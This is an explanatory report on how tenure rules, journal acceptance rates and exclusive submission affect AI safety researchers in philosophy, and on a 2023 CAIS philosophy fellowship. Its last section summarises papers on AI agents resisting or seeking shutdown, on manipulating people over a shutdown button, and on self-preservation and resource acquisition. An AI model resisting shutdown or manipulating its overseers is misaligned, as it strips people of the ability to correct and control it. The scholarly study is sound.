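# Journal publication requirements and the careers of AI safety researchers outside computer science

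## How academic careers came to depend on the kind of publication

AI safety is research on how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction, or the pursuit of goals their developers never intended. Computer scientists do much of this work, but a good deal of it lies outside their training. Engineers can train a model to follow instructions, but deciding whose instructions it should follow when two people want opposite things is a question for moral and political philosophy. Lawyers work out who pays when an AI agent causes a loss that nobody told it to cause. Economists study how competition affects a company's willingness to delay a product for more testing, and political scientists study how one government could check that another is keeping to an agreement on AI.

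Most AI safety researchers outside computer science work in university departments, or would like to, and these departments judge them mainly by peer-reviewed journal articles and, in some fields, books. Discussion of AI safety moves faster than journals and books do, and much of it takes place in conference papers, in papers posted online before review, and on public forums. A philosopher who publishes where other safety researchers will read her work may therefore get no credit for it when she comes up for promotion.

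### Tenure, and who reads the file

An academic career usually starts with a doctorate and often a few years on fixed-term contracts. Applicants then send departments a CV, writing samples and letters of recommendation, and a committee drawn largely from the department's own professors picks a few people to interview. In the United States, they compete for tenure-track posts, which are probationary and lead to one large review. Those who pass get tenure, a permanent appointment that the university can end only on narrow grounds. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) puts the maximum probation at seven years, with a decision by the end of the sixth. The average is 5.7 years, according to figures from the AAUP's 2022 survey in Times Higher Education. The University of Memphis' *Faculty Handbook* places the burden of proof on the candidate, who applies in the sixth year and,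 if refused, stays for one final year. Many other countries have no tenure review, but lecturers there face a similar judgement at each promotion.

The candidate's file contains a list of publications, evidence of teaching and of service to the university, and letters from outside scholars. Under Colorado State University's *Administrator and Committee Guide for Tenure and Promotion Application* (2025), the department assembles the file, and a promotion committee, the head of department, the dean and the provost (the chief academic officer) then review it in turn. Texas Woman's University's *Promotion and Tenure Calendar* gives dates for the later stages of a similar review: the dean reports by January 10, a university-wide committee by February 10, the provost by March 20 and the chancellor by April 10, and the governing board decides in May.

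As a candidate's file moves up through the university, its readers are less likely to know the subject. A dean who trained as a chemist and has a few weeks to read a stack of files will struggle to tell a strong article on moral uncertainty from a weak one, but she can see which journal published it. *The evaluation of scholarship in academic promotion and tenure processes* (Schimanski, Alperin and colleagues, 2018) reviews the literature on the United States and Canada and finds the practice of judging work by its journal throughout. Committee members can't all be experts in a candidate's field, and they have many candidates to assess. Outside letters are of limited help because some letter-writers also rely on the prestige of the publication list.

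Some universities' promotion templates include measures of the outlets where a candidate has published. The University of Texas at Austin's *Summary of Selectivity of Publication Outlets/Performance Venues*, one of the templates on its *2026-27 Promotion & Tenure* page, requires a table on the outlets' calibre, for instance their rankings or acceptance rates. The University of Maryland's *Reputation of Publication Outlets (Research) (Unit)* offers a model table with columns for journal, number of articles, impact factor (roughly, how often other papers cite the journal's recent articles in a year) and acceptance rate, but nothing that describes the articles themselves. Its first row lists five articles in *Psychological Review*, with an impact factor of 4.3 and an acceptance rate of 15%. One contributor to Anthropology News who has sat on a promotion committee recalls colleagues and administrators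 discussing the ranks of presses and journals without necessarily knowing them for sure.

According to a review by Schimanski and colleagues, most departments in the 1980s wanted excellence in at least one of research, teaching and service, but by the 2000s they expected all three and gave research the most weight. As early as 1989, 68% of respondents in a survey of 5,000 American faculty agreed that their institution needed better ways, besides publications, to evaluate scholarly performance. The review also found more flexibility than the forms suggest. Written guidelines are often vague, and at research universities outstanding work can override unwritten rules about how many articles a candidate needs.

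### One paper, four ways to publish it

Suppose a philosopher has finished a paper on whether a company may train an AI system to accept shutdown. She uploads it to a journal's website, usually without her name so that referees won't know who wrote it. An editor reads it first and may reject it without consulting anyone, which academics call a desk rejection. If it looks promising, the editor invites referees, typically two unpaid specialists. Several may decline before two agree. After reading their reports, the editor can reject the paper, accept it (rare on a first round) or ask her to revise and resubmit it, with no guarantee of acceptance. She may spend months on the changes, after which the referees often review the paper again and may want more. Once the editor accepts it, the journal copy-edits it and publishes it online, sometimes long before it appears in a numbered issue.

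Most journals require exclusive submission, so a researcher may not send a paper to a second journal while the first is considering it. If the first journal rejects the paper after nine months, she loses nine months and has to start again at the next one. In philosophy, where leading journals reject most submissions, a sound paper can go through several such rounds. With a probationary period of about six years, a paper she begins in the fourth year may come too late to help her. Jason Jackson, a contributor to Anthropology News, would like to know a journal's average time to publication, as well as its acceptance rate, before choosing where to submit.

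Computer science conferences review papers on a fixed schedule. Everyone submits by the same deadline, reviewers read during the same weeks, authors often get one chance to reply, and the organisers announce decisions on a date they published in advance, commonly a few months after the deadline. A rejected paper can go to the next conference. Accepted papers normally enter the proceedings as archival publications, which means that this version counts as the permanent one and usually rules out printing the same paper in a journal. Some conferences let authors present a paper without archival publication.

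Publishing at conferences rather than in journals does not put computer scientists at a disadvantage in their own field. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), a guidance document of the Computing Research Association, describes rigorously peer-reviewed conferences as the field's primary publication venue, "on par with or preferred to journals", and mentions acceptance rates below 20%. The association, which represents nearly 300 North American academic units, laboratories and companies, wrote the document for deans, provosts and presidents, many of whom come from fields with different publishing practices. Its longer companion, *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), adds that the quality of a venue is a useful but not definitive guide to the quality of a paper. It also reports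 that some branches of computing now put papers through a journal's review before the conference. This allows people from fields that require journal articles to take part, though in some cases the review takes longer.

The philosopher has two quicker options. She can post the full paper on a public server as a preprint (economists usually say "working paper"), before peer review or without it, and have readers within days. Or she can write it up for a forum such as LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum, where the first objections may arrive the same evening, perhaps from people who build the systems she is writing about. Neither option provides peer review, which is much of what a committee wants from a journal. Schimanski and colleagues found that preprints, working papers and blogs can help a career indirectly by making a scholar more visible. But candidates seldom include them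 in the tenure file, and reviewers may treat them as neutral or even count them against the candidate. The evidence is from 2018 or earlier, and attitudes, particularly to preprints, may have softened since.

### What promotion rules reward around the world

The broadest international comparison of promotion policies is *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion* (Lim, D’Ippoliti and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). Between 2016 and 2023, the team gathered 532 policies covering 121 countries, 314 from 190 academic institutions and 218 from 58 government agencies. They recorded which of 30 criteria each policy mentioned for promotion to full professor, and weighted the results by the number of active researchers in each country.

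| Criterion | Share of policies that mention it |
|---|---|
| Research outputs of any kind | 97% |
| Teaching | 93% |
| Research funding | 79% |
| Mentoring | 75% |
| Number of publications | 62% |
| Journal indexing (whether recognised databases list the journal) | 43% |
| Quality of publications, judged without metrics | 28% |
| Citations | 27% |
| Interdisciplinarity | 20% |

Counting of some kind is used in 92% of the policies and qualitative judgement of some kind in 77%, so many policies use both. Nearly four in ten don't mention the number of publications, and just over half don't mention journal indexing. National policies are more likely than university ones to include indexing. In the richer countries that Lim and colleagues group as the Global North, 89% of university policies use qualitative criteria, compared with 34% of national ones. A researcher whose promotion depends on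 a ministry's rules is less likely to persuade a committee that a forum post or a paper in a new, unindexed journal deserves credit.

On two of the four main patterns in the data, the criteria varied more within disciplines than between them, which seems to count against the idea that a researcher's discipline matters much. The most likely explanation is that a rule about "number of publications" reads the same in a philosophy department as in a computing one, and that disciplines differ when committees decide which publications to count. None of the 30 criteria separates conference papers from journal articles, so the study can't show whether this is right. The study is also limited by its sample, which grew through the contacts of the Global Young Academy, an association of early- and mid-career researchers, and does not represent individual countries. The policies concern full professors,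 a rank that most people reach many years after the decisions that keep them in academia or push them out. Written criteria are weak evidence of how committees apply them.

### The cost of working between disciplines

A lawyer or philosopher who works on AI safety will usually cite machine-learning papers that her colleagues have not read. *Slow convergence* (Berkes, Marion and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens to people with that sort of profile in biomedicine, following 154,021 people who received doctorates between 1970 and 2013. It scored each paper by the share of its references outside its main discipline, took each person's median score around the time of the dissertation, and counted a publishing career as over after five years without a paper.

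Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% of researchers had stopped publishing by year eight, while half of those in the broad middle had stopped only after more than 20 years. More interdisciplinary papers were less likely to end up with few citations, so the work was not worse by that measure. Researchers who began as interdisciplinary drifted back towards a single field, most steeply in the first years after graduation. The most narrowly disciplinary quarter also stopped publishing sooner than the middle group. *Research institutions tout the value of scholarship that crosses disciplines*, the popular account by Weinberg, Berkes and colleagues, omits this last finding and blames journals that won't take interdisciplinary papers and single-discipline committees that struggle to judge them. Both explanations are plausible, and the timing fits, because year eight is close to a tenure review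 for someone who first did a postdoc, but the data don't show why people stopped.

*Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* (Zheng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to AI safety because it includes the social sciences. Among 32,977 people who found tenure-track jobs in the United States, those with more interdisciplinary doctoral work were less likely to get jobs at the highest-ranked universities, except in mathematics and computing. In the social sciences, each 0.1 increase in interdisciplinarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with 10.5% lower odds of a job at a top-5% university. The disadvantage largely disappeared for people who moved to a different field from their doctorate. A political scientist who gets a post in a computing or information school may thus avoid a disadvantage she would have faced in a political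 science department. Everyone in the sample had found a job, so the study can't show how many interdisciplinary applicants found none.

*Interdisciplinarity, huh*, an opinion piece by an academic at a British management school, gives one aggrieved account of how publication requirements work in practice, which the statistics leave out. His contract requires articles in journals with one of the top grades on a business-school list. He and a linguist analysed more than 15,000 YouTube comments about artificial wombs, and their article went to a respected humanities journal that is not on the list. As far as his department is concerned, he writes, he "might as well not be doing it". A colleague who studies salmon farming with natural scientists has to split one project into several articles so that each author's department will recognise one.

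Academics seem less constrained in what they publish once their jobs are secure. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) traced 12,611 American academics in the sciences, engineering and social sciences from five years before tenure to five years after. Publication rates rose steeply before tenure, typically peaking the year before it, and then fell in economics, sociology and political science. After tenure, about two-thirds of the academics took up at least one new topic, and their work became more novel, though fewer of their papers were highly cited. This pattern is consistent with academics putting off risky subjects until their jobs are safe, but it doesn't prove that they do. AI changes so quickly that a subject someone postpones for six years may no longer exist in the same form.

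These findings may not fully apply to AI safety. None of the three statistical studies covers philosophy or law, and biomedicine depends on laboratories and large grants in a way that legal or philosophical work on AI does not. Someone who stops publishing on AI safety may have taken a job at an AI company or a policy institute, so a halt in publishing does not necessarily mean a failed career. Demand for AI-related work may also reduce the penalty. *AI in the Philosophy Job Market*, a 2026 guest post on Daily Nous, searched philosophy job advertisements from 2013 onwards and found that AI-related jobs made up a growing share, although a job in AI ethics may go to someone who does not work on safety. The general finding that academic careers favour people whose work their own discipline can easily place probably holds for AI safety, but the size of the penalty there is unknown.

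Much depends on local rules. Disciplines and countries differ in what counts towards jobs, promotions and grants, how long researchers take to produce it, and what they change in response, whether that is the venue, the topic, their writing style or their job.

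## Philosophy: low acceptance rates and one journal at a time

### What philosophy departments ask for

*What Should Count for Tenure and Promotion* (2022), an essay on the blog of the American Philosophical Association (APA), calls peer-reviewed articles and books "the gold standard" for hiring, tenure and promotion. The essay endorses this standard because referees filter out weak work and improve the rest.

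Some departments specify how many publications they expect. Under Saint Louis University's *Rank and Tenure Procedures and Criteria* (2026), a philosopher needs, as a rule of thumb, the equivalent of at least five to seven peer-reviewed articles, or a book of at least five chapters. The department would not recommend anyone with fewer than five articles unless they were of the highest quality and unusually influential, and it may turn down someone with six or more if it judges the articles to be weak. Chapters in peer-reviewed collections can count as much as articles. Philosophical writing for the public earns credit according to its impact, and a forum post on AI safety would probably fall into this category, if it counted at all. Conference talks and papers still under review may count for less than publications.

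Only work from the probationary period counts, unless the university agreed in writing to credit earlier work. A philosopher who starts in the autumn has 60 months before she must apply, by September 1 of her sixth year, and her outside reviewers need her work four months before that deadline. An article counts once an editor sends a letter of acceptance. Because philosophy journals take so long, the department expects most candidates to have only a few articles accepted, perhaps one or two, at the third-year review. A candidate who is on track at that point may need three or four more acceptances in the next two and a half years.

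The University of Pittsburgh's philosophy department sets no such number. Under the university's *Criteria and Guidelines for Tenure and Promotion to Associate Professor* (2025), the department relies on its own reading of a candidate's work and on outside experts, though the quantity of publications and the prestige of the outlets can still be "important indicators". Invited lectures, grants and fellowships strengthen a case but "cannot substitute for scholarly publications". The department's school asks for special care with interdisciplinary candidates, with extra expertise on the committee where necessary. It also asks outside reviewers where else the candidate could compete for a tenured post, and the department expects the case to be easier to make if they name other highly ranked philosophy departments. A philosopher whose best-known work on AI appeared at a computing conference would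 need reviewers who know that work and can also vouch for her as a philosopher.

According to guidelines from Arizona State University (2020), philosophers there do not normally have a book when they come up for tenure, and an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* may count like an article. Whitman College's *Philosophy Scholarship Guidelines* (2011) list "top-tier" journals, all with acceptance rates of 2–7%, and include a second-hand report that five articles in such journals were enough for tenure at Northwestern University.

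There is less evidence on how many articles it takes to get hired. *Do We Still Value the Dissertation?* (Chronicle Vitae, 2017) reported that graduate students were publishing so much that J. David Velleman, a philosopher at New York University, proposed that journals refuse their work and that departments discount it at tenure. At Saint Louis, an article from graduate school may help someone get hired, but by default it does not count towards tenure.

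### How few papers the journals accept

The *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's most prestigious journals, received 403 papers in the first half of 2025. By July 1 it had desk-rejected 192 of them, after an average of 17 days, and rejected another 63 with comments, after an average of 77 days. It had asked for nine papers to be revised and resubmitted, and had accepted one. Another 30 had been withdrawn or had failed an initial check, and 108 were still under consideration.

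The single acceptance highlighted in Daily Nous' *Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025) makes the journal look more selective than it is, because it excludes papers submitted in 2024 and accepted in 2025. One commenter, extrapolating from the previous year, estimated that the journal accepted closer to 20 papers in those six months. Leading philosophy journals also very rarely accept a paper without revisions, so almost any paper from early 2025 that would eventually be accepted was still under review or back with its author. The philosopher Brian Weatherson noted in the comments that the journal seemed to have accepted 90% of revised papers the year before, and he expected about nine of the 2025 papers to be accepted. That is about 3% of the 295 papers that had received some decision or dropped out. The final rate could be higher, because the 108 undecided papers probably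 include many that had passed the initial screening.

Figures for *Ethics*, another leading journal, are easier to interpret because they follow one year's submissions almost to the end. The journal received 510 papers in 2022. By April 2024, it had dealt with all but one and accepted 10, or 2%.

Authors report better odds at *Philosophical Studies*, a well-regarded journal that has also published an issue on AI safety. They reported 743 first verdicts on the journal's APA Journal Surveys page. Editors accepted 46 of these papers outright and 106 after changes, a total of 20.46%. Verdicts took 4.2 months on average. Editors accepted about four-fifths of the papers that authors revised and resubmitted.

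Authors chose whether to take part in this survey, and they may be readier to report a success or an outrageous delay than a routine desk rejection. An outright acceptance rate of 6% does look high given that, by Weatherson's account, the *Philosophical Review* had gone several years without accepting any paper unrevised. The 50 latest reports, from August 2024 to May 2026, are less encouraging, with five acceptances and an average wait of about 4.8 months. Graduate students sent in 19 of them and academics off the tenure track sent in 17, so much of the waiting falls on people who do not yet have a secure job. Decisions took from a few days to 18.6 months, and the longest wait ended in a rejection for an author on the tenure track.

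Philosophers disagree about why the rates are so low. One commenter on Daily Nous blamed the discipline for creating "false scarcity" by attaching so much importance to a ranking of journals. Editors replied that printing is cheap or unnecessary, but somebody has to pay for typesetting and managing editors, and universities outside the elite give academics less and less time for editing. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran added that readers can take in only so many papers a year, so the rejection rate rises as submissions do. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (BJPS) has kept its acceptance rate fairly stable while submissions have risen substantially, and it now has a long queue for print. Its editors decided against a pause in accepting papers because waiting would hurt early-career philosophers most.

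### The arithmetic of exclusive submission

Because a paper can be at only one journal at a time, these delays add up. If every journal has the same chance *p* of accepting the paper and takes an average of *t* months to decide, the paper will need an average of 1/*p* submissions and *t*/*p* months to be accepted. With the *Philosophical Studies* figures, a 20.46% acceptance rate and 4.2 months per decision, that means about 4.9 submissions and 20.5 months, not counting time for revisions.

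The spread around that average is wide. About half of all papers would be accepted within three attempts, or a little over a year. One in ten would still not be accepted after ten attempts, which take three and a half years.

A philosopher can, however, have several papers under review at once, each at a different journal. Suppose she finishes one every six months, starting six months into the job, so she has finished nine by month 54. She keeps submitting each paper until a journal accepts it or her 60 months end. In the table, *t* stays at 4.2 months and *p* varies.

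| Chance of acceptance at each journal | Average wait for one paper | Chance that a paper ready on day one has no acceptance after five years | Acceptances she can expect from nine papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14 months | 1% | 7.2 |
| 20.46% | 20.5 months | 4% | 6.2 |
| 10% | 42 months | 23% | 4.2 |
| 5% | 84 months | 49% | 2.5 |
| 2% | 210 months | 75% | 1.1 |

If journals accept about 20% of submissions, a researcher with nine papers can expect six acceptances, which meets Saint Louis University's rule of thumb. If they accept 10%, the rate in the 50 latest survey reports, she can expect about four, fewer than the department normally requires.

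These figures depend on the strong assumptions that the chance of success is the same at every journal, that the author resubmits on the day of each rejection, and that she never runs out of suitable journals. In practice, authors improve their papers between attempts and move on to less selective journals, which raises *p*. The most selective journals also take less than 4.2 months, because they reject so many papers without sending them to referees. The *Journal of Philosophy* took about 34 days on average for the papers it had decided by July 2025. If journals with a 2% acceptance rate were that quick, the average wait in the bottom row would fall from 17.5 years to under five.

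Other simplifications make the table's estimates too optimistic. It leaves out the months an author spends on revisions and the second round of review. It also treats all papers as equally good. If half of them have a 30% chance at each journal and the other half a 10% chance, the average chance is 20%, but the average wait is 28 months rather than 21, because the weaker papers take so long to be accepted. Some journals restrict authors further. BJPS will not consider two papers by the same author at once, so a philosopher of science with two finished papers has to send one of them elsewhere or hold it back.

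A wait of 20 months can affect the content of a philosopher's paper on AI safety as well as her career. Two years may make little difference to an argument about what would give an AI system interests of its own, but a paper that relies on how current AI agents behave will probably seem dated, and its author may have to update her examples at every resubmission.

### Preprints and anonymous review

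A preprint would bring her readers sooner, but it may delay the journal's decision. BJPS hides authors' names from both its editors and its referees. The journal allows preprints, but its editors warn that they slow down review by making it harder to find qualified people who don't already know who wrote the paper. They suggest submitting the paper under a different title with a paraphrased abstract.

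Referees are hard to find even without this problem. BJPS editors invite two people and replace anyone who declines or doesn't answer, which they may have to do twenty times or more. Those who accept agree to report within four weeks, but the editors cannot enforce this. In a small field like the philosophy of AI safety, the people who know enough to referee a paper are also the most likely to have read it on a preprint server or argued with its author on a forum. An early version that is useful to the field therefore leaves fewer referees who don't know who wrote the paper.

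BJPS also holds discussion notes, short pieces that usually make one small point, to a much higher standard than full articles. A philosopher who finds a mistake in someone else's argument about AI will therefore usually have to write a full article around the correction to publish it in a journal.

The wait for print matters less, because BJPS puts the final draft of an accepted paper online within a few weeks. Its editors say hiring committees and funders mostly treat that as publication.

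### Whether the system rewards caution

Many philosophers believe that this system favours cautious, narrow papers. *How Risk-Averse is Academic Philosophy?* (2023) quotes part of an editorial in which John Symons, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that incentives in the United States favour "cautious and modest research agendas" early in a career. He says young philosophers got ahead by picking a narrow niche and satisfying the few specialists in it. In the Daily Nous discussion, Timothy Scriven found it hard to imagine a journal now accepting W. V. Quine's 1951 classic "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", because it is imaginative but in many ways sloppy. Easwaran said that as a referee he would have liked to tell Quine to shorten the first four sections and keep the eye-opening fifth. But he conceded that people find it easier to engage with arguments and ask for more precision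 in them.

Low acceptance rates and submitting to one journal at a time give authors a reason to be cautious. If a safe paper has a 20% chance of acceptance at each journal and a bold one has a 10% chance, the bold paper takes 21 months longer on average, a delay few people can risk late in their probation. This reason holds only if bold papers are less likely to be accepted, and neither Symons nor the commenters offer data on that.

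Some evidence suggests that editors and universities may well prefer ambitious work to cautious work. The *Journal of Philosophy* desk-rejected three times as many papers as it rejected with comments, so nitpicking referees can't account for most of its rejections. BJPS is strict about short notes because it wants to save its pages for "substantial, novel contributions". Saint Louis University prefers a few very good articles to a longer list of poor ones, and Pittsburgh looks for originality. One commenter on Daily Nous complained that the journal *Mind* had gone almost forty years without a paper in aesthetics. If true, that is a bias against a topic, which even a cautious paper would not escape. AI safety could face the same kind of bias at some journals.

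Testing the claim properly would require following bold and cautious papers of similar quality from submission to decision, which can't be done with the totals that journals publish. It is plausible that philosophers with a deadline choose to write safer papers on AI, but the evidence so far is mostly testimony.

### Judging fewer works

Committees could relieve the pressure by reading less of each candidate's work. The philosopher Annette Baier suggested that departments decide tenure by reading only the candidate's "four best articles", so that pregnancy and childcare would not count against women who published less. In a 2015 post on "slow philosophy", Jennifer Whiting of the University of Pittsburgh asked what would happen if the APA set a maximum number of pages for a tenure decision, such as 100 or 175. Daily Nous' *Revisiting "Slow Philosophy"* (2026) returned to the idea because recent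 technology has strengthened the case for it. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), Max Noichl estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance.

The newsletter Real Nous describes Whiting's proposal in more detail. Candidates would choose 50,000 to 80,000 words of their best published work (three to five articles or a book), and the committee would ignore everything else. A candidate with five good articles would gain nothing from a sixth unless it was better than one of them. Referees would also see fewer papers written only to lengthen a list. The main objection to Whiting's post was that such a rule penalises people who do a lot of good-enough work. The newsletter's author, a full professor at a teaching-focused institution, agrees with Whiting that the present system favours quantity so heavily that a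 push the other way is worthwhile, and would assess public philosophy separately.

Theoretical computer scientists proposed something similar in 2026, after AI had made it much easier to prove theorems and write them up. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a statement by a group of theory faculty responding to a report from a working group at the Simons Institute, a research centre for the field. The faculty ask hiring departments to consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. They also want departments to test more thoroughly whether candidates understand their own work, for instance through a "chalk talk" at the blackboard. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist and former department chair, broadly supports this and asks why it took AI for the field to put quality first.

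Some hiring committees in Europe already ask applicants to attach three papers. Sophie Huiberts has sat on several committees, and she reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* (2026) that all of them did this. Only one or two of the jobs she applied for had the same requirement.

*Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (Pal and Park, 2026) models what such reforms might do. Applicants in the model have high, medium or low potential. Those with high or medium potential choose between deep study, which gives them real understanding, and shallow study with AI, which takes less effort but doesn't. High-potential applicants produce many papers either way, while medium-potential applicants do so only if they use AI. Low-potential applicants have neither papers nor understanding. Recruiters know only whether an applicant has many papers and whether she passed a test, such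 as an interview. Applicants who understand the field always pass, and the others fail with probability τ, the accuracy of the test.

A recruiter gains *A* from hiring someone with many papers, a further *B* if that person understands the field, and *r* from hiring nobody. If *A* is at least as large as *r*, a long list of papers is enough to justify hiring someone. In the only equilibrium (where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone), recruiters then hire everyone with many papers, whether or not they pass the test, and no applicant studies deeply, however good the test is.

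If *A* is smaller than *r*, studying deeply can be worthwhile. In one equilibrium, only high-potential applicants study deeply, and recruiters hire people who have many papers and pass the test. In Pal and Park's example, 30% of applicants have high potential, 50% medium and 20% low, and the test is 90% accurate. Recruiters then hire all the high-potential applicants and the tenth of the medium group who pass by luck, so about 86% of hires understand their field (0.3/(0.3 + 0.05)). In another equilibrium, high- and medium-potential applicants both study deeply and recruiters hire anyone who passes, which raises the share to about 98%.

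Pal and Park treat a cap on the number of papers as a reduction in *A*, and a chalk talk as an increase in τ. A cap can therefore make the test matter. But whenever *A* is below *r*, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody studies deeply and nobody is hired, because recruiters assume that anyone who passes was lucky. A single department can't escape this equilibrium by changing its own rules, so departments would have to commit together. The problem gets worse if high-potential applicants can use AI to produce far more papers than anyone else, because they may then stop studying deeply once *A* reaches half of *r*. Departments that lower *A* by valuing output less must also value understanding more, or they won't want to hire people with many papers who pass. In the example, with *r* set to 1, recruiters will hire these people only if *B* is at least 0.58 when *A* is 0.5, and at least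 0.93 when *A* is 0.2.

The model contains no data, treats understanding as either complete or absent, and assumes that nobody learns by working with AI. Pal and Park had mathematics and the theoretical sciences in mind, where AI has done the most to separate results from understanding. The model also leaves out journals, so every paper counts the same wherever it appears and no one waits for a decision. It therefore can't show whether a cap would make philosophers less dependent on journals.

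Real Nous's version of Whiting's rule would leave that dependence in place, because candidates choose from their publications. It would still help some people, such as the philosopher in the table who gets four acceptances at a 10% rate. She falls short at Saint Louis but would have a full file under a limit of three to five articles. However, committees with fewer articles to compare may pay more attention to where each one appeared. Candidates would then have a reason to hold out for the journals that accept 2% of submissions, and they would wait longer.

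The computer scientists' statement is less restrictive, since it refers to "works" and does not require a journal or a conference. A chalk talk also gives a committee evidence about the candidate that does not come from a referee. The European practice that Huiberts describes goes further in principle. Institutions that sign the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) commit not to judge research by the journal it appeared in, and she says that reminding colleagues of this quickly silences those who still count papers and check conference rankings. All of this depends on committees reading the work. Fortnow passes on the saying that "Deans can't read but they can count," and when he was chair, he asked each applicant for a single paper and was not sure that anyone always read it.

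That saying is about a job that journals do for outsiders. Habgood-Coote (2024), in *What are philosophy journals for?*, lists six purposes of a publication system: communication, directing readers' attention, credit, filtering for quality, editing and keeping a record. He complains that reformers usually think about one or two of these and neglect the effects on the rest. A limit on the number of works changes how departments give credit, but deans would still need journals to filter for quality. He also discusses a more radical proposal by Heesen and Bright, under which philosophers would post papers on a free archive without prior review and readers would review them afterwards. That would end the journal requirement and make philosophy work more like an AI safety forum. Habgood-Coote expects it to make archiving harder and the writing worse, and thinks an archive might develop the familiar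 problems of online platforms. The 2025 guidelines of Whiting's own department set no limit on the number of works and still allow a journal's prestige to count.

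## A fellowship that turned AI safety into philosophy articles

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, paid a group of philosophers to work on AI safety for seven months. One of the philosophers and the founder of CAIS then edited an issue of a respected philosophy journal that included many of the group's papers. This approach did not require any philosophy department to change its rules.

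### Who took part and what it cost

CAIS advertised the fellowship on PhilJobs, a job board for philosophers, and moved its deadline to fit the discipline's hiring season. The advertisement, *Research Fellow*, offered eight places from January 9 to August 4, 2023. Each came with a $60,000 grant and $20,000 for housing, as well as travel, student fees and two free meals a day. Applicants needed a doctorate in philosophy, finished or in progress, but no experience with AI. Guest speakers included senior philosophers such as Peter Railton and Hilary Greaves, and researchers from the AI company DeepMind.

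Eleven philosophers took part: Mitchell Barrington, William D'Alessandro, J. Dmitri Gallow, Simon Goldstein, Jacqueline Harding, Frank Hong, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, Nicholas Laskowski, Robert Long, Nathaniel Sharadin and Elliott Thornley. They were at different career stages. Barrington was a PhD student at the University of Michigan, and D'Alessandro was a postdoctoral fellow in Munich. Kirk-Giannini was an assistant professor at Rutgers University–Newark. Goldstein was an associate professor at the Dianoia Institute of Philosophy in Australia, where Gallow was a senior research fellow.

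The fellowship was a risk for anyone without a permanent job. One commenter on *Announcing a Philosophy Fellowship for AI Safety* was unsure about taking seven months off a PhD and asked whether fellows could continue their existing research. The organisers replied that the work was full-time, so fellows would have to do any unrelated research in their free time. Kirk-Giannini had joined the faculty in 2019, according to Rutgers University, so on a standard tenure clock the fellowship fell in his fourth year. Seven months away from his other work would help his tenure case only if the new papers counted towards it.

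Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, recommended a grant of $1,433,000 for the fellowship. According to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*, the February 2023 grant also paid for a workshop on adversarial robustness (how well AI models withstand inputs meant to make them fail) and for prizes at a machine-learning conference. If all eleven fellows received the advertised $80,000 in stipend and housing, the total was $880,000, or 61% of the grant.

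The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* reports that the fellows wrote eighteen original papers. Dividing the whole grant by eighteen gives about $80,000 a paper, which overstates the cost because the money had other uses. The fellows also received $50,000 to run a workshop for technical and conceptual researchers, and wrote opinion pieces for outlets such as the *Boston Globe*.

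### Safety problems in a form that philosophers could referee

CAIS asked its fellows to look for unclear concepts in the AI safety literature, analyse them using philosophical methods and publish the results. In practice, this often meant connecting a safety problem to an existing debate in philosophy.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. AI researchers had posed this question in 2015. Thornley concedes that it is more an engineering problem than a philosophical one. But he expects the solution to include conditions on the agent's preferences and a proof that these conditions produce the right behaviour, and decision theorists have experience supplying both.

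In Thornley's set-up, the agent expects someone to press the button with probability *g* if it leaves the button alone. It can also try to prevent the pressing, which lowers the probability to *f*, or try to cause it, which raises the probability to *h*. Suppose, more simply than Thornley does, that the agent maximises expected value, and that it assigns a value of *u* to staying on and *v* to shutting down. Compared with leaving the button alone, trying to prevent the pressing changes the agent's expected value by (*g* − *f*)(*u* − *v*), which is positive whenever it prefers to stay on. Trying to cause the pressing changes it by (*h* − *g*)(*v* − *u*), which is positive whenever the agent prefers to shut down. The agent therefore has a reason to interfere unless it values the two outcomes exactly equally.

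Thornley's first theorem reaches a similar conclusion for a much wider class of agents. His second suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one outcome to the other. The third shows that the more an agent cares about the future, the more it will give up now to control the button later.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. A system that gained a dangerous ability would then presumably use it to turn itself off, which would alert its developers. An obvious worry is that the system would manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button, as Thornley's first theorem would predict, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that developers can overcome this. Thornley cites their paper as forthcoming, and both papers came out in the same journal, so philosophers could follow the disagreement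 without reading a forum.

Other fellows questioned a well-known argument for expecting catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any goal gives an AI system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources, a thesis he calls instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental divergence*, Gallow (2024) tests this by treating the system's desires as a random draw from all possible desires. His draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, gives the example of an AI that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, which hoarding resources would only delay.

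Gallow finds that a rational agent with random desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later, but not towards survival or resources as such. He concludes that the argument supports Bostrom's fears weakly at best. In *Promotionalism, orthogonality, and instrumental convergence*, Sharadin (2024) reaches an even more reassuring conclusion about the same argument by examining what it means for an action to "promote" a goal.

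In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) asks whether an AI system that follows moral rules would be safe. Deontology, the family of moral theories that judges acts by duties and prohibitions, looks promising because many versions forbid harming people. D'Alessandro argues that an AI system can be moral or safe without being both. An abusive chatbot is safe if only a few researchers can talk to it and they ignore its insults. An AI system could also follow a respectable moral theory and still endanger humanity.

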